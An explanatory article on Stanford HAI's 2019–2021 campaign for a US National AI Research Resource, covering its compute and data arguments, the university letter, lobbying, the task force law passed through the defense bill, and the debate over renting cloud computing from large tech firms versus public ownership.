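# Stanford HAI's campaign for a National AI Research Resource, 2020–2021

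## What Stanford HAI asked for and why

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US federal effort to give academic researchers the computing power, data and expert help they need for artificial intelligence (AI) research. It grew out of a campaign that Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) ran in 2019 and 2020 for what it called a National Research Cloud. HAI recruited the presidents and provosts of 22 universities and asked the government to appoint a task force to plan the service. Congress ordered the task force in the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act, which became law on January 1, 2021 as part of the annual defense bill. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds basic research, launched a trial version of the NAIRR in January 2024.

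HAI was barely a year old when it made its full case for a National AI Research Resource. Stanford announced the institute in March 2019, promising it would work with industry, governments and nonprofits, according to Campus Technology's *New Stanford Institute Focuses on Human Benefits of AI* (2019). Its co-directors were John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former Stanford provost (the university's chief academic officer), and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who created ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures for training image recognition systems. Li was chief AI scientist at Google Cloud until 2018, as VentureBeat noted.

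### Computing, data and expertise

Most of the AI at issue consists of networks of artificial neurons, which are simple mathematical operations stacked in layers. Developers train a network by running thousands or millions of examples through it. Larger networks and larger sets of examples require more processing power, which people in the field call "compute". A laboratory can buy its own machines or rent time over the internet on the commercial cloud, which is run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and similar companies. Researchers who rent pay with grant money or cloud credits, which are prepaid or donated allowances.

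Li and Etchemendy set out their plan on March 28, 2020 in a Stanford HAI post, *National AI Research Resource* (2020). It would give academic researchers affordable high-end computing, large government datasets held in a secure cloud environment, and the expertise to use both. In a slide presentation, *The Need for a National Research Cloud for Human-Centered AI Research*, Li described this expertise as the staff needed to deploy the technology across the country. Li also promised "substantially discounted" hardware in the slides, so HAI was not necessarily offering it free.

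Li and Etchemendy were most specific about data. They named the records of Medicare, the military health program TRICARE and the Veterans Administration, and suggested that researchers with privacy-protected access could improve Americans' health while cutting costs. They added that government weather data could help forecast crop yields and dangerous storms.

### The argument of March 2020

Li and Etchemendy began by writing that federal money for university research had made possible the laser, gene sequencing, the internet and GPS. They described AI as a direct outgrowth of the same system, which companies then carried further. They also blamed "declining government investment in basic and foundational research". They gave no figures for either the history or the decline. The history may be familiar enough not to need them, but a figure would have helped support the claim about declining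 investment.

Li and Etchemendy then argued that universities could no longer afford to compete. As evidence, they cited Meena, a chatbot that Google had announced in January 2020. They wrote that Google had used nearly $1.5 million of compute to train it, a sum out of reach for most corporations, let alone academics. They gave no source, but the figure matches a calculation published eight weeks earlier in TechTalks' *Artificial intelligence* (2020). Google had trained Meena for 30 days on 2,048 cores of its own AI chips. At the public rental price of $32 an hour for 32 cores, that would have cost $1,474,560.

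That figure is a rental price, not a cost that Google reported. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* cautions that what technology companies pay internally is quite different from what they charge customers. The rental price is arguably the better number for HAI's purposes, since a university without its own machines would pay something like it. It covers only one training run and excludes failed attempts and salaries. The example therefore supports the narrow claim that an ordinary academic group could not have built Meena.

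The broader claim was that computing costs were rising beyond what universities in general could afford. William Crumpler, a research assistant at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, made that case in the center's *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*. He cited a 300,000-fold increase between 2012 and 2018 in the compute used for the largest training runs. Had compute followed Moore's law, the long-running trend in how many transistors fit on a chip, it would have grown only sevenfold. Crumpler acknowledged that cloud prices were falling but said demand was rising much faster.

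The 300,000-fold figure comes from *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis by OpenAI, the company that later built ChatGPT. OpenAI measured computing in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion operations per second for one day. Training AlexNet, an image recognition system from 2012, took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, on two graphics cards running for less than a week. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, the amount of computing used doubled every 3.4 months. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is a small error compared with 300,000-fold growth.

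The choice of systems matters more. OpenAI picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, so the trend describes the most compute-intensive work in the field. It also listed important results that had needed very little. The Transformer, the 2017 network design on which Meena's is based, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 15 times as much as AlexNet. The variational autoencoder, an influential method for generating data, took less than a thousandth of AlexNet's total. Li's slides nonetheless presented the 300,000-fold growth as an increase in the compute "needed for AI leadership", although OpenAI had measured what headline projects used rather than what a researcher needs to lead. The two were closer on policy, because OpenAI also urged governments to consider more funding for academic AI research.

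Later cost estimates support the direction of HAI's warning. At the end of 2020, in *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, Li cited an estimate of $5 million to $10 million for the compute behind GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training* cites an estimate of $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra from the 2025 edition of the AI Index, HAI's annual survey of the field. That estimate, also based on rental prices, is about 130 times the Meena figure.

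Stanford HAI also complained of unequal access among universities. Etchemendy told Axios, in *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research*, that "if you're at a college in a state like Kansas," there was no way to do this research. That is true of training a model like Meena but too strong for AI research in general, given the results on OpenAI's list that needed little computing power. Researchers also had some federal help with cloud access through CloudBank, a program the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched in 2020 to connect them with commercial clouds.

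Li and Etchemendy wrote that industry or government controlled most of the large datasets, but they gave no measure of how much research this prevented. Later in 2020, Li wrote that the richest data lay "behind the walls of large companies". The National Research Cloud would have opened government records but not company data, so it would have addressed only part of the problem.

Li and Etchemendy warned that this exclusion threatened America's position in AI and could harm the public, the economy and national security. Crumpler argued that academics who cannot keep up with corporate laboratories grow discouraged and take jobs there, so students lose their teachers and the country loses the long, risky projects that universities tolerate better than companies do. Power over the technology would then collect in a few firms. Li also wrote that a lack of compute and data "accelerates the brain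 drain" of talent into industry. Neither Li nor Crumpler offered evidence that people left because they lacked compute. Li's slides showed that the number of new AI doctorates grew by an average of 4% a year from 2010 to 2017 and by 22% in 2018, but not where the graduates went.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in collaboration with HAI. Most academics did not name compute as a major factor that could push them into an industry job, but they reported more often than their industry counterparts that their compute needs were growing faster than their access. *Resource Democratization*, a paper on the survey, reported more concern about talent and data than about compute, with few differences between academia and industry. Heavy users of compute were more concerned about it.

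This counts against the brain-drain step, at least insofar as compute drives the drain. It gives more support to HAI's claim of a data shortage, which had the least evidence behind it in 2020, though the data researchers lack may not be Medicare records. Musser, lead author on CSET's survey report, warned policymakers against planning for "a few important but anomalous language models". Such models have since become central to the field, so the warning is dated, and academics might well answer the survey differently today.

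HAI's argument ended with a request for a government-led task force drawn from academia, government and industry. Li and Etchemendy wrote in March that it should "establish" a National Research Cloud, whereas Li's slides asked only for one to "explore" the idea. The weaker request needs little evidence, because a reader can doubt the brain drain and still want experts to study the problem. Going straight to a national service would require showing that it is better than alternatives such as larger research grants, which most of CSET's respondents said they would find useful. HAI had not shown this by March 2020. In February 2021, after the law had passed, Stanford students were taking a course on how to design the cloud, and one of them, Shushman Choudhury, described the task as making "a well-crafted case for why a national research cloud is worth the cost" (Stanford HAI, *How to Build a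 National AI Research Resource*, 2021).

### The joint letter

Li and Etchemendy wrote that HAI had organized the presidents and provosts of 22 leading universities to sign a letter to the President and Congress. HAI later described the group as 22 of the country's top 30 universities for computer science. Apart from Stanford, the members are hard to identify. Potomac Officers Club's *Stanford Proposes Creation of National AI Research Cloud* called them "unnamed". MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, named nine universities that endorsed the task force bill on June 30, 2020, among them Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and Ohio State. But the letter was organized the year before, and endorsing the bill doesn't show that a university had signed it.

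The contents are better known because several people described or quoted them. Martin (2022), in *Stanford University Asks Govt to Create Joint Research Cloud*, reported that the signatories wanted the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to set up a bipartisan task force from academia, industry and government. The task force would rank academic researchers' computing needs, identify useful datasets and write a plan "that ramps up over the next five years". According to Crumpler's summary, the signatories cited the cost of Meena and also estimated that training a state-of-the-art system on the commercial cloud cost tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars. That estimate is well below the Meena figure and probably closer to what an ambitious academic project would have faced. They wanted free or discounted hardware and software, support staff, more open public data and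 new methods of keeping that data confidential.

Stanford HAI left most of the design to others. According to Potomac Officers Club, the letter contained only a few recommendations. One was to model the cloud on facilities run by a federal science agency, with the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Energy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology as the candidates. In her slides, Li left the task force to decide how to keep research secure, how to protect private data at a national scale, and whom to choose as partners. The choice of partners included whether the government should rent computers from technology companies or build its own, which became the main dispute over the proposal.

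Accounts of when the letter went out conflict. HAI began organizing it in 2019. In the post of March 28, 2020, Li and Etchemendy wrote that university leaders now had to deal with the pandemic, so "we decided to hold off on issuing the joint letter". MeriTalk's *Academia Calls for Government-Led National Research Cloud* (2020) reported HAI's call on April 6. Potomac Officers Club, relaying MeriTalk, described a letter to the White House and Congress. Martin wrote that HAI had issued it, in an article now dated December 2022 that must be older, because it treats Donald Trump as the sitting president. Crumpler wrote that the universities had submitted it. At the end of June 2020, VentureBeat reported that Stanford and the others had sent it "last year", meaning 2019. Two days later, in *Top US AI Research Institutes and Tech Companies Support National AI Research*, Yuan (2020) wrote only that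 22 universities had signed it.

VentureBeat's date contradicts HAI's own account, since HAI was still withholding the letter in March 2020. The reporter most likely mistook the year HAI organized the letter for the year it went out. The April reports deserve more weight. They include details missing from the March post, such as the agencies whose facilities might serve as models, so people outside HAI knew what the letter contained by about April 6. It remains unclear whether HAI ever formally delivered the letter to the President and Congress, since HAI could have let reporters see it without sending it.

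Stanford's own later accounts also vary, but are easier to reconcile. Stanford RegLab's *Building a National AI Research Resource* dates the first call for a research cloud to late 2019, while HAI wrote in 2021 that it had asked the government for a task force in early 2020. These can both be true, since Li and Etchemendy named a National Research Cloud in Stanford HAI's *We Need a National Vision for AI* (October 22, 2019) and publicly requested a task force the following March.

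### Two different price tags

In the October essay, Li and Etchemendy asked for at least $120 billion over ten years for American AI as a whole. Of the $12 billion a year, $7 billion would go to research, $3 billion to education and $2 billion to entrepreneurs. The National Research Cloud was one idea within the research portion, and they gave it no budget of its own. They put the government's existing commitment to AI research and development at nearly $1 billion for 2020.

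They also did not put a price on the research cloud in the March post. At the end of 2020, Li wrote that the initiative would devote $1 billion to $10 billion a year to it over ten years, or $10 billion to $100 billion in total. That range is too wide to serve as a budget. The upper figure of $10 billion a year is also more than the $7 billion a year that Li and Etchemendy had requested in 2019 for all public AI research, including the cloud.

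## Getting the task force into law

Stanford University lobbied Congress for the bill that created the task force, as *Building a National AI Research Resource* disclosed in October 2021. HAI had commissioned the white paper on the cloud's design, which Stanford law professor Daniel Ho wrote with colleagues. Russell Wald, HAI's director of policy and a co-author of the paper, had built a coalition of academic, civil society and industry supporters and lobbied for the bill. HAI was new to Washington, but Wald had worked in government affairs for Stanford since 2013.

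### Stanford's lobbying

Organizations that employ federal lobbyists must report every quarter which bills they lobbied on. In a U.S. Senate *Lobbying Report* (2020) signed on April 16, Stanford listed the annual defense bill and a broad AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, but nothing about a research cloud. In the next U.S. Senate *Lobbying Report* (2020), signed on July 13, it added the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act, introduced in both chambers in June. Stanford listed the act again in a U.S. Senate *Lobbying Report* (2021) signed on January 15, two weeks after the bill became law.

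The filings confirm that Stanford lobbied on the bill but give few details of how. Stanford reported contacting the House, the Senate, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Department of Energy about science issues. The form groups contacts by subject, so some of those offices may have heard only about other science bills. The form has no space for individual meetings and combines all of an organization's lobbying spending into one total, so the cost of this campaign is unknown.

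Stanford named two lobbyists in these reports, Ryan Adesnik and Megan Arleth, but not Wald. It may not have had to list Wald, because federal law counts an employee as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the person's work for the employer over three months.

After Li and Etchemendy posted their idea online, the academics promoted it to "their political representatives and industry contacts", according to a New York Times article that apicciano reposted in *National Research Cloud Coming*. The article gave no dates for these conversations. It remains unclear who first approached the sponsors and who wrote the first draft of the bill.

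In Stanford HAI's *Congress Gets Serious About Artificial Intelligence* (2021), deputy director Michael Sellitto said that HAI "can take some credit for the idea". The bill's definition of the resource supports this claim, since it combines computing, data and user support, much as Li and Etchemendy had done in March. But Congress was already working on AI legislation, and the Trump administration had proposed doubling federal spending on AI research by 2022. HAI's lobbying probably had more to do with the law covering a research cloud than with Congress passing an AI law at all.

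### The sponsors and their reasons

Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the Senate bill on June 4, 2020. They were the founding co-chairs of the Senate AI Caucus. Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat whose district included Stanford, introduced the House bill the same day with Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, and Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat.

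One of Portman's reasons was that China was "focused on toppling" American leadership in AI, as MeriTalk reported. His other reason was fairness. He wanted any American with talent in computer science to be able to pursue good ideas, and told The New York Times that "you shouldn't have to work at Google to have access to this technology". In the same article, Eshoo spoke of "a real challenge" from China.

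The other three sponsors' reasons are harder to tell apart, because neither MeriTalk nor The New York Times quoted Heinrich, Gonzalez or Sherrill individually. All five sponsors said in a joint statement that the bill was critical to keeping the country's global lead in AI research. That argument is closer to Portman's first reason than to the second.

Six more House Democrats later signed on, according to LegiScan's *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (2020): Brenda Lawrence of Michigan, Anthony Brindisi of New York, Seth Moulton of Massachusetts, and Ro Khanna, Adam Schiff and Jerry McNerney of California. The House bill ended with eight Democratic sponsors and one Republican, Gonzalez, so it was only narrowly bipartisan.

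### The coalition of June 2020

Nine universities endorsed the bill on June 30: Stanford, Ohio State, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon, Duke, Johns Hopkins, Pennsylvania State, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Los Angeles. Four were in the original sponsors' home states, which may be a coincidence, though recruiting universities there would have made sense.

VentureBeat reported that more than 20 organizations backed the idea. They included Amazon's cloud division, Google, IBM, the chipmaker Nvidia and two nonprofits: the software developer Mozilla and the Allen Institute for AI, a research laboratory in Seattle. The Washington Times (2020) also named Microsoft. According to The New York Times, the organizations said they were willing to support the project and take part in it.

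Some of the bill's industry supporters also reported lobbying on it. A company that appears from its address and signatory to be IBM listed the House bill in a U.S. Senate *Lobbying Report* (2020) that July. An organization that appears to be TechNet, a technology trade group, listed both versions in a U.S. Senate *Lobbying Report* (2021) the following January. A company based in Redmond, Washington, presumably Microsoft, reported lobbying on cloud computing and AI policy in a U.S. Senate *Lobbying Report* (2020) but did not name this bill. That report was signed on July 20, so it would not show any lobbying later that year.

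The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defense, was another ally. Its chair, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, supported the plan by the end of June. Although its focus was national security, the commission itself argued partly from fairness, writing that a research cloud would support "more equitable growth of the field" and spread AI expertise across the country. Ho and colleagues quoted that endorsement in October 2021, so it does not show what the commission had told Congress before the vote.

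### Three arguments for one bill

Supporters could back a national research cloud for different reasons. Universities wanted resources they could not afford, and Etchemendy said the cloud would help "all colleges and universities" with research and teaching. Members of Congress who were worried about China could support it as a way to keep the country's lead.

The plan also offered cloud companies the prospect of new business. Researchers would be "government-subsidized customers of the tech giants", The New York Times wrote. In a statement published by The Washington Times, Jeff Dean, who led Google's research division, said that giving academics the cloud computing they needed for large experiments would speed up American progress. Dean did not mention sales. Google might have backed the plan out of a sincere belief in that goal or an interest in selling more computing, and the endorsement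 does not show which mattered more. The companies' commercial interest later became the main criticism of the plan.

These arguments are compatible until someone has to set priorities. A program to widen access would spread computing over many colleges, while one meant to beat China might concentrate it in a few strong laboratories. Cloud companies would gain from either if the government rented their machines. The bill's supporters did not have to choose between these goals, because the bill left the allocation of resources to the task force.

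The risk that a central research hub would give foreign spies a new target also weakened the China argument, though its supporters rarely discussed it. The Washington Times warned of this risk at a time when the National Institutes of Health had identified 399 scientists "of possible concern" over undisclosed foreign ties. The sponsors had partly anticipated the problem, since their bill already ordered an assessment of security requirements and a framework for controlling access. But studying the risk would not reduce it, and the hub would be harder to secure if more people could use it.

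The bill covered only publicly available datasets and did not require companies to release anything, so the newspaper was less persuasive when it suggested that Google might have to "hand over the keys" to data on its users' movements. Google declined to tell the newspaper whether it would share that data through a research cloud.

### From committee to the defense bill

The House referred its bill, H.R. 7096, to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, and the Senate sent its version, S. 3890, to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Neither bill got any further. ProPublica's *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (2020) lists no action on the Senate bill after its introduction.

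About four weeks after the bill was introduced, The New York Times reported that its sponsors planned to offer the text as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year since the early 1960s, which makes it a reliable way to pass measures that might never get a vote of their own.

The task force became section 5106 of the final defense bill. It was part of Division E, which contained the U.S. Congress' *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), a wider law that also set up a White House office, an interagency committee and an advisory committee for AI. The Hill's *Landmark artificial intelligence legislation should become law* (2020) reported that the division took up 63 of the bill's 4,517 pages and that nearly 20 congressional committees had to approve it. The task force's passage therefore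 depended on committees with very different interests accepting the wider AI package, as well as on the defense bill's momentum.

President Trump vetoed the defense bill on December 23, 2020. He objected that it did not repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. He also opposed its requirement to rename military bases that honored Confederates and its limits on withdrawing troops from abroad. None of these objections concerned the research resource, so the veto is not evidence that the White House opposed it. The House voted to override the veto on December 28 and the Senate on January 1, 2021, when the bill became law. Attaching the task force to the defense bill had exposed it to an unrelated dispute, but the bill also had the two-thirds majorities needed to override the veto.

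### What the law ordered

*National AI Research Resource Task Force* (2020), the section enacted in the US Code, defines the resource as a system that gives "researchers and students across scientific fields" access to computing. The computing must be housed with publicly available, AI-ready government and non-government datasets, and the system must provide educational tools and user support.

This definition is close to what HAI requested in March, with two important differences. HAI had wanted privacy-protected access to government health records that are not publicly available, and the definition does not cover them. The task force could still take up the question, because it also had to recommend ways around the barriers to using "high-quality government data sets". The section also omits the word "cloud", as the original bills did, though supporters and reporters kept using it. Inside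 Tech Media's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Create National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2020) called S. 3890 the "National Cloud Computing Task Force Act", but the U.S. Congress' *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (2020) has the same title in the Senate as in the House. The neutral word "resource" left room for government supercomputers as well as rented machines.

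The law gave the task force twelve seats, all for technical experts in AI or related subjects. Four went to federal agencies, four to universities and four to private organizations, which could include both cloud companies and nonprofits. The directors of the National Science Foundation and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, or people they designated, would co-chair the task force and choose the other members. The law reserved no seats for experts in privacy or civil rights, but it required the task force to consult civil rights and disability rights groups.

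Congress ordered the task force to investigate whether a national resource was feasible and advisable, and to propose a roadmap for it. The roadmap had to cover:

- goals and measures of success
- which agency or organization should run the resource, and who should oversee it and allocate its computing
- the technical capabilities and expert staff it would need
- barriers to using government data
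- security, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- how to sustain it, including federal money and private partnerships
- milestones and the duties of each agency

Nearly all of these requirements concern how to build the resource. The task force could conclude that the resource was a bad idea, but the law still required a plan for creating and sustaining one. The law did not explicitly require a comparison with alternatives such as larger research grants, and the lack of that comparison was the biggest gap in HAI's original case.

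Congress made several changes to the House bill, the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020*, before it became law.

| | As introduced, June 2020 | As enacted, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal seats | Four from anywhere in the federal government | Four from the new interagency AI committee |
| Interim report | 6 months after all appointments | 12 months after all appointments |
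| Final report | 3 months after the interim report | 6 months after the interim report |
| Staff | Federal employees on loan, plus outside hires | Federal employees on loan |
| Pay for outside members | Travel expenses, with no rule on salaries | Travel expenses, with an explicit ban on compensation |
| Rights to assess | Privacy and civil liberties | Privacy, civil rights and civil liberties |

Congress also changed the list of bodies the task force had to consult. It removed a military research agency and an intelligence research agency, but their parent organizations are on the final list. It added the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the rights groups. Health and Human Services runs Medicare, whose records HAI had said it wanted. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which holds other records HAI wanted, is on neither list.

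The universities wanted the White House science office to set up the task force, but Congress gave that job to the National Science Foundation, in coordination with the White House. The law required milestones, but not the ranking of computing needs or the five-year plan in the universities' letter. A ranking would have been useful, because no one knew much in 2020 about what academics lacked.

### What asking for a plan gained and postponed

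Congress usually funds a program in two steps. An authorization law permits or orders the program, and a separate appropriation law provides the money. The NDAA is an authorization law, and its task force section authorized only a study of the research resource, not the resource itself. In March 2021, Sellitto said, "There's no funding yet".

In March 2020, Eshoo also wrote to the House Appropriations Committee requesting funds for AI research and development, ExecutiveGov reported. The request covered the field in general and did not give the research cloud a budget.

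The task force could operate on very little money because its outside members were unpaid and its staff came on loan from federal agencies. This made the bill much easier to support, even for legislators who doubted the whole idea, than one with HAI's eventual price tag of at least $1 billion a year would have been. "This is a logical first step," Portman told The New York Times, adding that the task force would have to work out how to pay for the cloud and govern it.

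The law allowed 120 days for appointments and then 18 months for the two reports, so even on schedule the final plan would not arrive until about November 2022, nine months later than under the original bill. OpenAI had found that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months, so a plan based on the needs of 2021 could be out of date by the time Congress was ready to fund it. The slower schedule did allow more consultation, and the longer list of agencies and rights groups gave the task force more to do.

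By asking for a plan, Congress also put off the decisions most likely to divide the coalition. It did not choose an agency to run the resource, decide which researchers would get how much computing, or say whether the government should buy machines or rent them. The law did require a plan for "ownership" of the resource, but it defined ownership as responsibility for putting the resource into operation, developing it and staffing it, so the agency that owned it could still rent every computer from Amazon or Google.

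## Deciding whose computers to use: the dispute over Big Tech

The task force could plan a service that rented computers from commercial clouds, used government-owned machines, or did both. John Etchemendy wanted to rent. Soon after the law passed, he told the journal Science that building a supercomputer center would be "a huge mistake" because "it would be obsolete within a few years". He argued that cloud companies were doing the innovation and spent heavily to keep their machines up to date. That October, AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) quoted the interview in a public comment opposing the whole project.

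Etchemendy was right that computers age quickly. The National Academies' *Range of Operational Models* (2016) describes advanced computing equipment as having a very short working life compared with telescopes or particle accelerators. But an aging machine can still be useful. Summit, a supercomputer at the federal Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the world's fastest in 2018 and still the second fastest in 2020, and the Department of Energy has typically kept such machines for about seven years, according to Ho and colleagues' October 2021 white paper. Cloud companies also have to replace aging machines, and customers pay for the replacements through their fees.

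Renting doesn't guarantee the latest equipment either. According to *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* (2026), the biggest cloud companies often keep their newest AI chips and largest groups of linked machines for their own teams or a few partners.

### The white paper's plan

Ho and colleagues recommended both renting and building computers. The government would start by expanding the National Science Foundation's CloudBank program to subsidize time on commercial clouds. It would also pay for a pilot of publicly owned machines to test whether they could provide a similar service in the long run. Contractors or grant recipients would build these machines, and a national laboratory or university center could run them.

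Renting first would get the service started sooner. A new public system would take about two years to build, plus the time needed to choose a contractor. Many AI researchers already used commercial cloud software, and no one had shown that a public system could be as easy to use on a national scale. But owning computers costs less than renting them if researchers keep them busy.

Ho and colleagues proposed a basic allocation for every academic whose university lets them lead research projects. Students would get access through these academics, and anyone who needed more computing would apply for it. Canada's academic computing network, Compute Canada, already worked this way, and about 15% of its lead researchers won extra computing in a competition. Ho and colleagues left the size of the basic allocation to a later study, although it would largely determine the service's cost.

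### What renting would cost

Ho and colleagues compared Summit with renting the same computing power from Amazon for five years. Summit has 27,648 graphics chips, the type of processor used for most AI training. Amazon offered the same chips in machines of eight, so matching Summit would take 3,456 machines.

The cost estimate for Summit, roughly $192 million, included the maximum construction budget of $155 million, $15 million for one-time engineering, about $15 million for maintenance, and some interest. The estimate for Amazon was based on the cheapest published plan, extended from three years to five, with a 10% discount that one major university had negotiated.

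If researchers used the machines constantly, renting would cost 7.5 times as much as Summit, or about $1.44 billion. Amazon would have to cut its standard price by 88% to match Summit. If demand instead peaked for 8.4 hours a day, five days a week, and fell to zero in between, renting would cost 2.8 times as much as Summit, or about $540 million.

The second scenario is hard to follow. Ho and colleagues based it on the assumption that AI training chips sit idle 30% of the time, but 42 peak hours are only a quarter of a week. They also treated it as a lower limit on the cost of renting, but renting could cost less if researchers used the machines even less. If the bill kept falling in proportion to use, renting would cost the same as Summit at about 15 peak hours a week.

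*Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) describes scientific work as sporadic, whereas commercial pricing favors steady, long-term use. A single laboratory with occasional projects may therefore do better renting by the hour. A national service would probably be busier, because a machine shared by thousands of users can run queued jobs through nights and weekends.

A bigger problem is that the $192 million covers little of the cost of running Summit. Ho and colleagues reported elsewhere in the chapter that Oak Ridge's computing facility had requested $225 million for 2021 to operate all its systems, but they did not give Summit's share. If Summit's electricity, staff and building cost more than about $70 million a year on top of maintenance, renting would have been cheaper in the second scenario. With constant use, owning would have been cheaper even if Summit had accounted for the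 facility's entire budget. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that they might have missed some running costs and gave this as a reason to try a pilot first.

They also collected comparisons from institutions that ran their own machines:

| Comparison | Cost of renting as a multiple of owning |
|---|---|
| Purdue University, five years | 2.7 (Amazon), 3.2 (Microsoft), 5.5 (Google) |
| Indiana University, three-year Amazon rental | 2.5 |
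| Virginia Tech, five years | 8.8 (Amazon) |
| Compute Canada, 2016 | 4 to 10 |
| Summit, five years | 2.8 to 7.5 (Amazon) |

All five comparisons favor owning computers, which is fairly good evidence that owning saves money for a busy research service. But the institutions had already chosen to run their own machines, so they may have been unusually well placed to save money that way. Compute Canada also accepted lower availability in return for its savings. The prices date from 2021 or earlier and may not hold for today's chips.

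### Whether donated credits would be enough

Some free-market critics thought the government should leave the job to technology companies, which could give academics cloud credits. Ho and his co-authors described this objection in The Hill's *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?* but named no one who held it. They replied that universities had found commercial clouds three to eight times as expensive as their own systems. They also pointed to the government's satellite images, which cost about $600 each until 2008. Once the images were free, researchers used them to study global warming and poverty, and the estimated benefits were $3 billion to $4 billion a year.

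Neither reply fully answers the objection. Donated credits cost the government nothing, however expensive the cloud is, and the satellite example shows the value of free data rather than of public computers. A better reply is that companies might give too little or attach conditions. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists, gave users 30 hours of graphics chip time a week, and 15% of them exceeded the limit. This suggests small free allowances are enough for most people but not for the heaviest users, whom HAI was most worried about.

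### The case against renting from Big Tech

The most detailed opposition came from the AI Now Institute, then at New York University, and Data & Society, two groups that research the social effects of technology. Amba Kak, Brittany Smith, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker signed the groups' response to the task force's request for public comment on how to build the resource.

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society argued that only the large technology companies could supply enough computing in the short or medium term. These companies owned the machines and also the software and tools that researchers used. Whittaker told FedScoop (*Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*) that only these companies could afford the hundreds of engineers and data center operators needed, and that even the CIA used Amazon for its AI infrastructure.

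If so, most of the public money would go to those companies. The two groups quoted Etchemendy's case for renting as evidence that supporters intended this. They also noted how often HAI and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence spoke of "public-private partnerships". A project meant to spread access to AI would then give the companies more control over research and make them harder to regulate, just as President Biden was trying to limit their power.

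The claim about supply is too strong. Compute Canada served about 16,000 researchers with five systems at universities, and the Department of Energy used two of the world's three fastest supercomputers. Still, the government would have to buy its machines from companies. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that these suppliers also operated in concentrated industries and that a major technology company would probably build any public system. Public ownership would give the government control of the machines, but it wouldn't keep public money from large companies.

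Google and IBM replied in FedScoop's *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR*. Andrew Moore, Google Cloud's AI director, said none of the large AI companies thought one firm should be the only supplier. Moore favored giving researchers a choice of clouds, as CloudBank did, and IBM recommended linking several kinds of system. These approaches would help researchers avoid depending on a single company, but they don't address the concern that a few companies would together gain more power, because most of the money could still go to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

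Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, argued that the critics had misjudged the market. Omaar wrote in *Innovation Wars* that those three companies had only about 10% of the market for high-performance and AI computing, behind companies that sold chips, servers and storage. Omaar gave no source for the figure, which counts chipmakers such as Nvidia as competitors of the cloud companies even though chipmakers also supply them. In any case, a company's share of all existing computing does not show how much of a new program's budget it would receive.

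Omaar also pointed out, more convincingly, that the task force planned a mix of cloud and on-site machines. The proportions would largely determine how much money the cloud companies received, and the task force had not settled them when the critics wrote.

In The Hill, Ho and his co-authors answered that AI research was already concentrated in private companies and would become more so if the government did nothing. They wrote that new AI PhDs were now twice as likely to enter industry as academia, while a decade earlier they had been equally likely to enter either. This supports their claim that the balance had shifted, but renting computers from the same companies could still make those companies more powerful. Most academics in CSET's survey also did not consider compute a major reason to leave academia.

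They also cited Facebook's dismissal of its own research on Instagram's harm to teenage girls as a reason to support research outside companies. However, a public computer would not give outsiders Facebook's internal data. Ho and colleagues were more cautious in the white paper, writing that the research cloud would not prevent power from centralizing in the technology industry and was not "a tool of antitrust".

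Critics may have influenced Ho and colleagues' plan. Smith attended a feedback session on the white paper in August 2021, as did at least one person from AI Now who did not want to be named. Ho and colleagues wrote that concerns about Big Tech and other criticisms had led them to consider public machines seriously. Their plan gave public ownership a much larger role than Etchemendy had given it in January.

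### Other objections and alternatives

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society also thought HAI defined AI research too narrowly. Legal scholars, anthropologists, historians and community organizations had done important work on AI that required little or no computing. Ho and colleagues did count people who study AI's effects on society as AI researchers, and would have let academics from any field use the service, but access to a supercomputer does little for a historian who needs a salary or an archive.

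The two groups wanted the National Science Foundation to spend the money differently. The foundation had already committed $220 million to AI research institutes, and the groups proposed expanding that program to neglected subjects and ending its joint funding with companies. They also suggested scholarships for underrepresented students, fellowships for social researchers in federal agencies, and public forums where people harmed by AI could influence its design. These proposals would help researchers whom a computing service might overlook, but would do little for a computer scientist who needs to train or test a large model.

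The two groups cited social harms from discrimination in housing, finance and hiring, and from biased language models. Ho and colleagues replied that academics with their own computing resources could investigate such problems independently. That is plausible for bias in models that researchers can run themselves, but less so for systems that companies keep secret.

The environmental dispute was mostly about how to put the technology industry's emissions in context. The two groups compared the industry's carbon footprint to that of aviation and attributed 45% of the industry's footprint to data centers. Omaar saw some truth in those numbers but replied that information and communications technology produced only about 1.4% of global emissions and could help other industries cut theirs. Neither side estimated what the research resource would emit.

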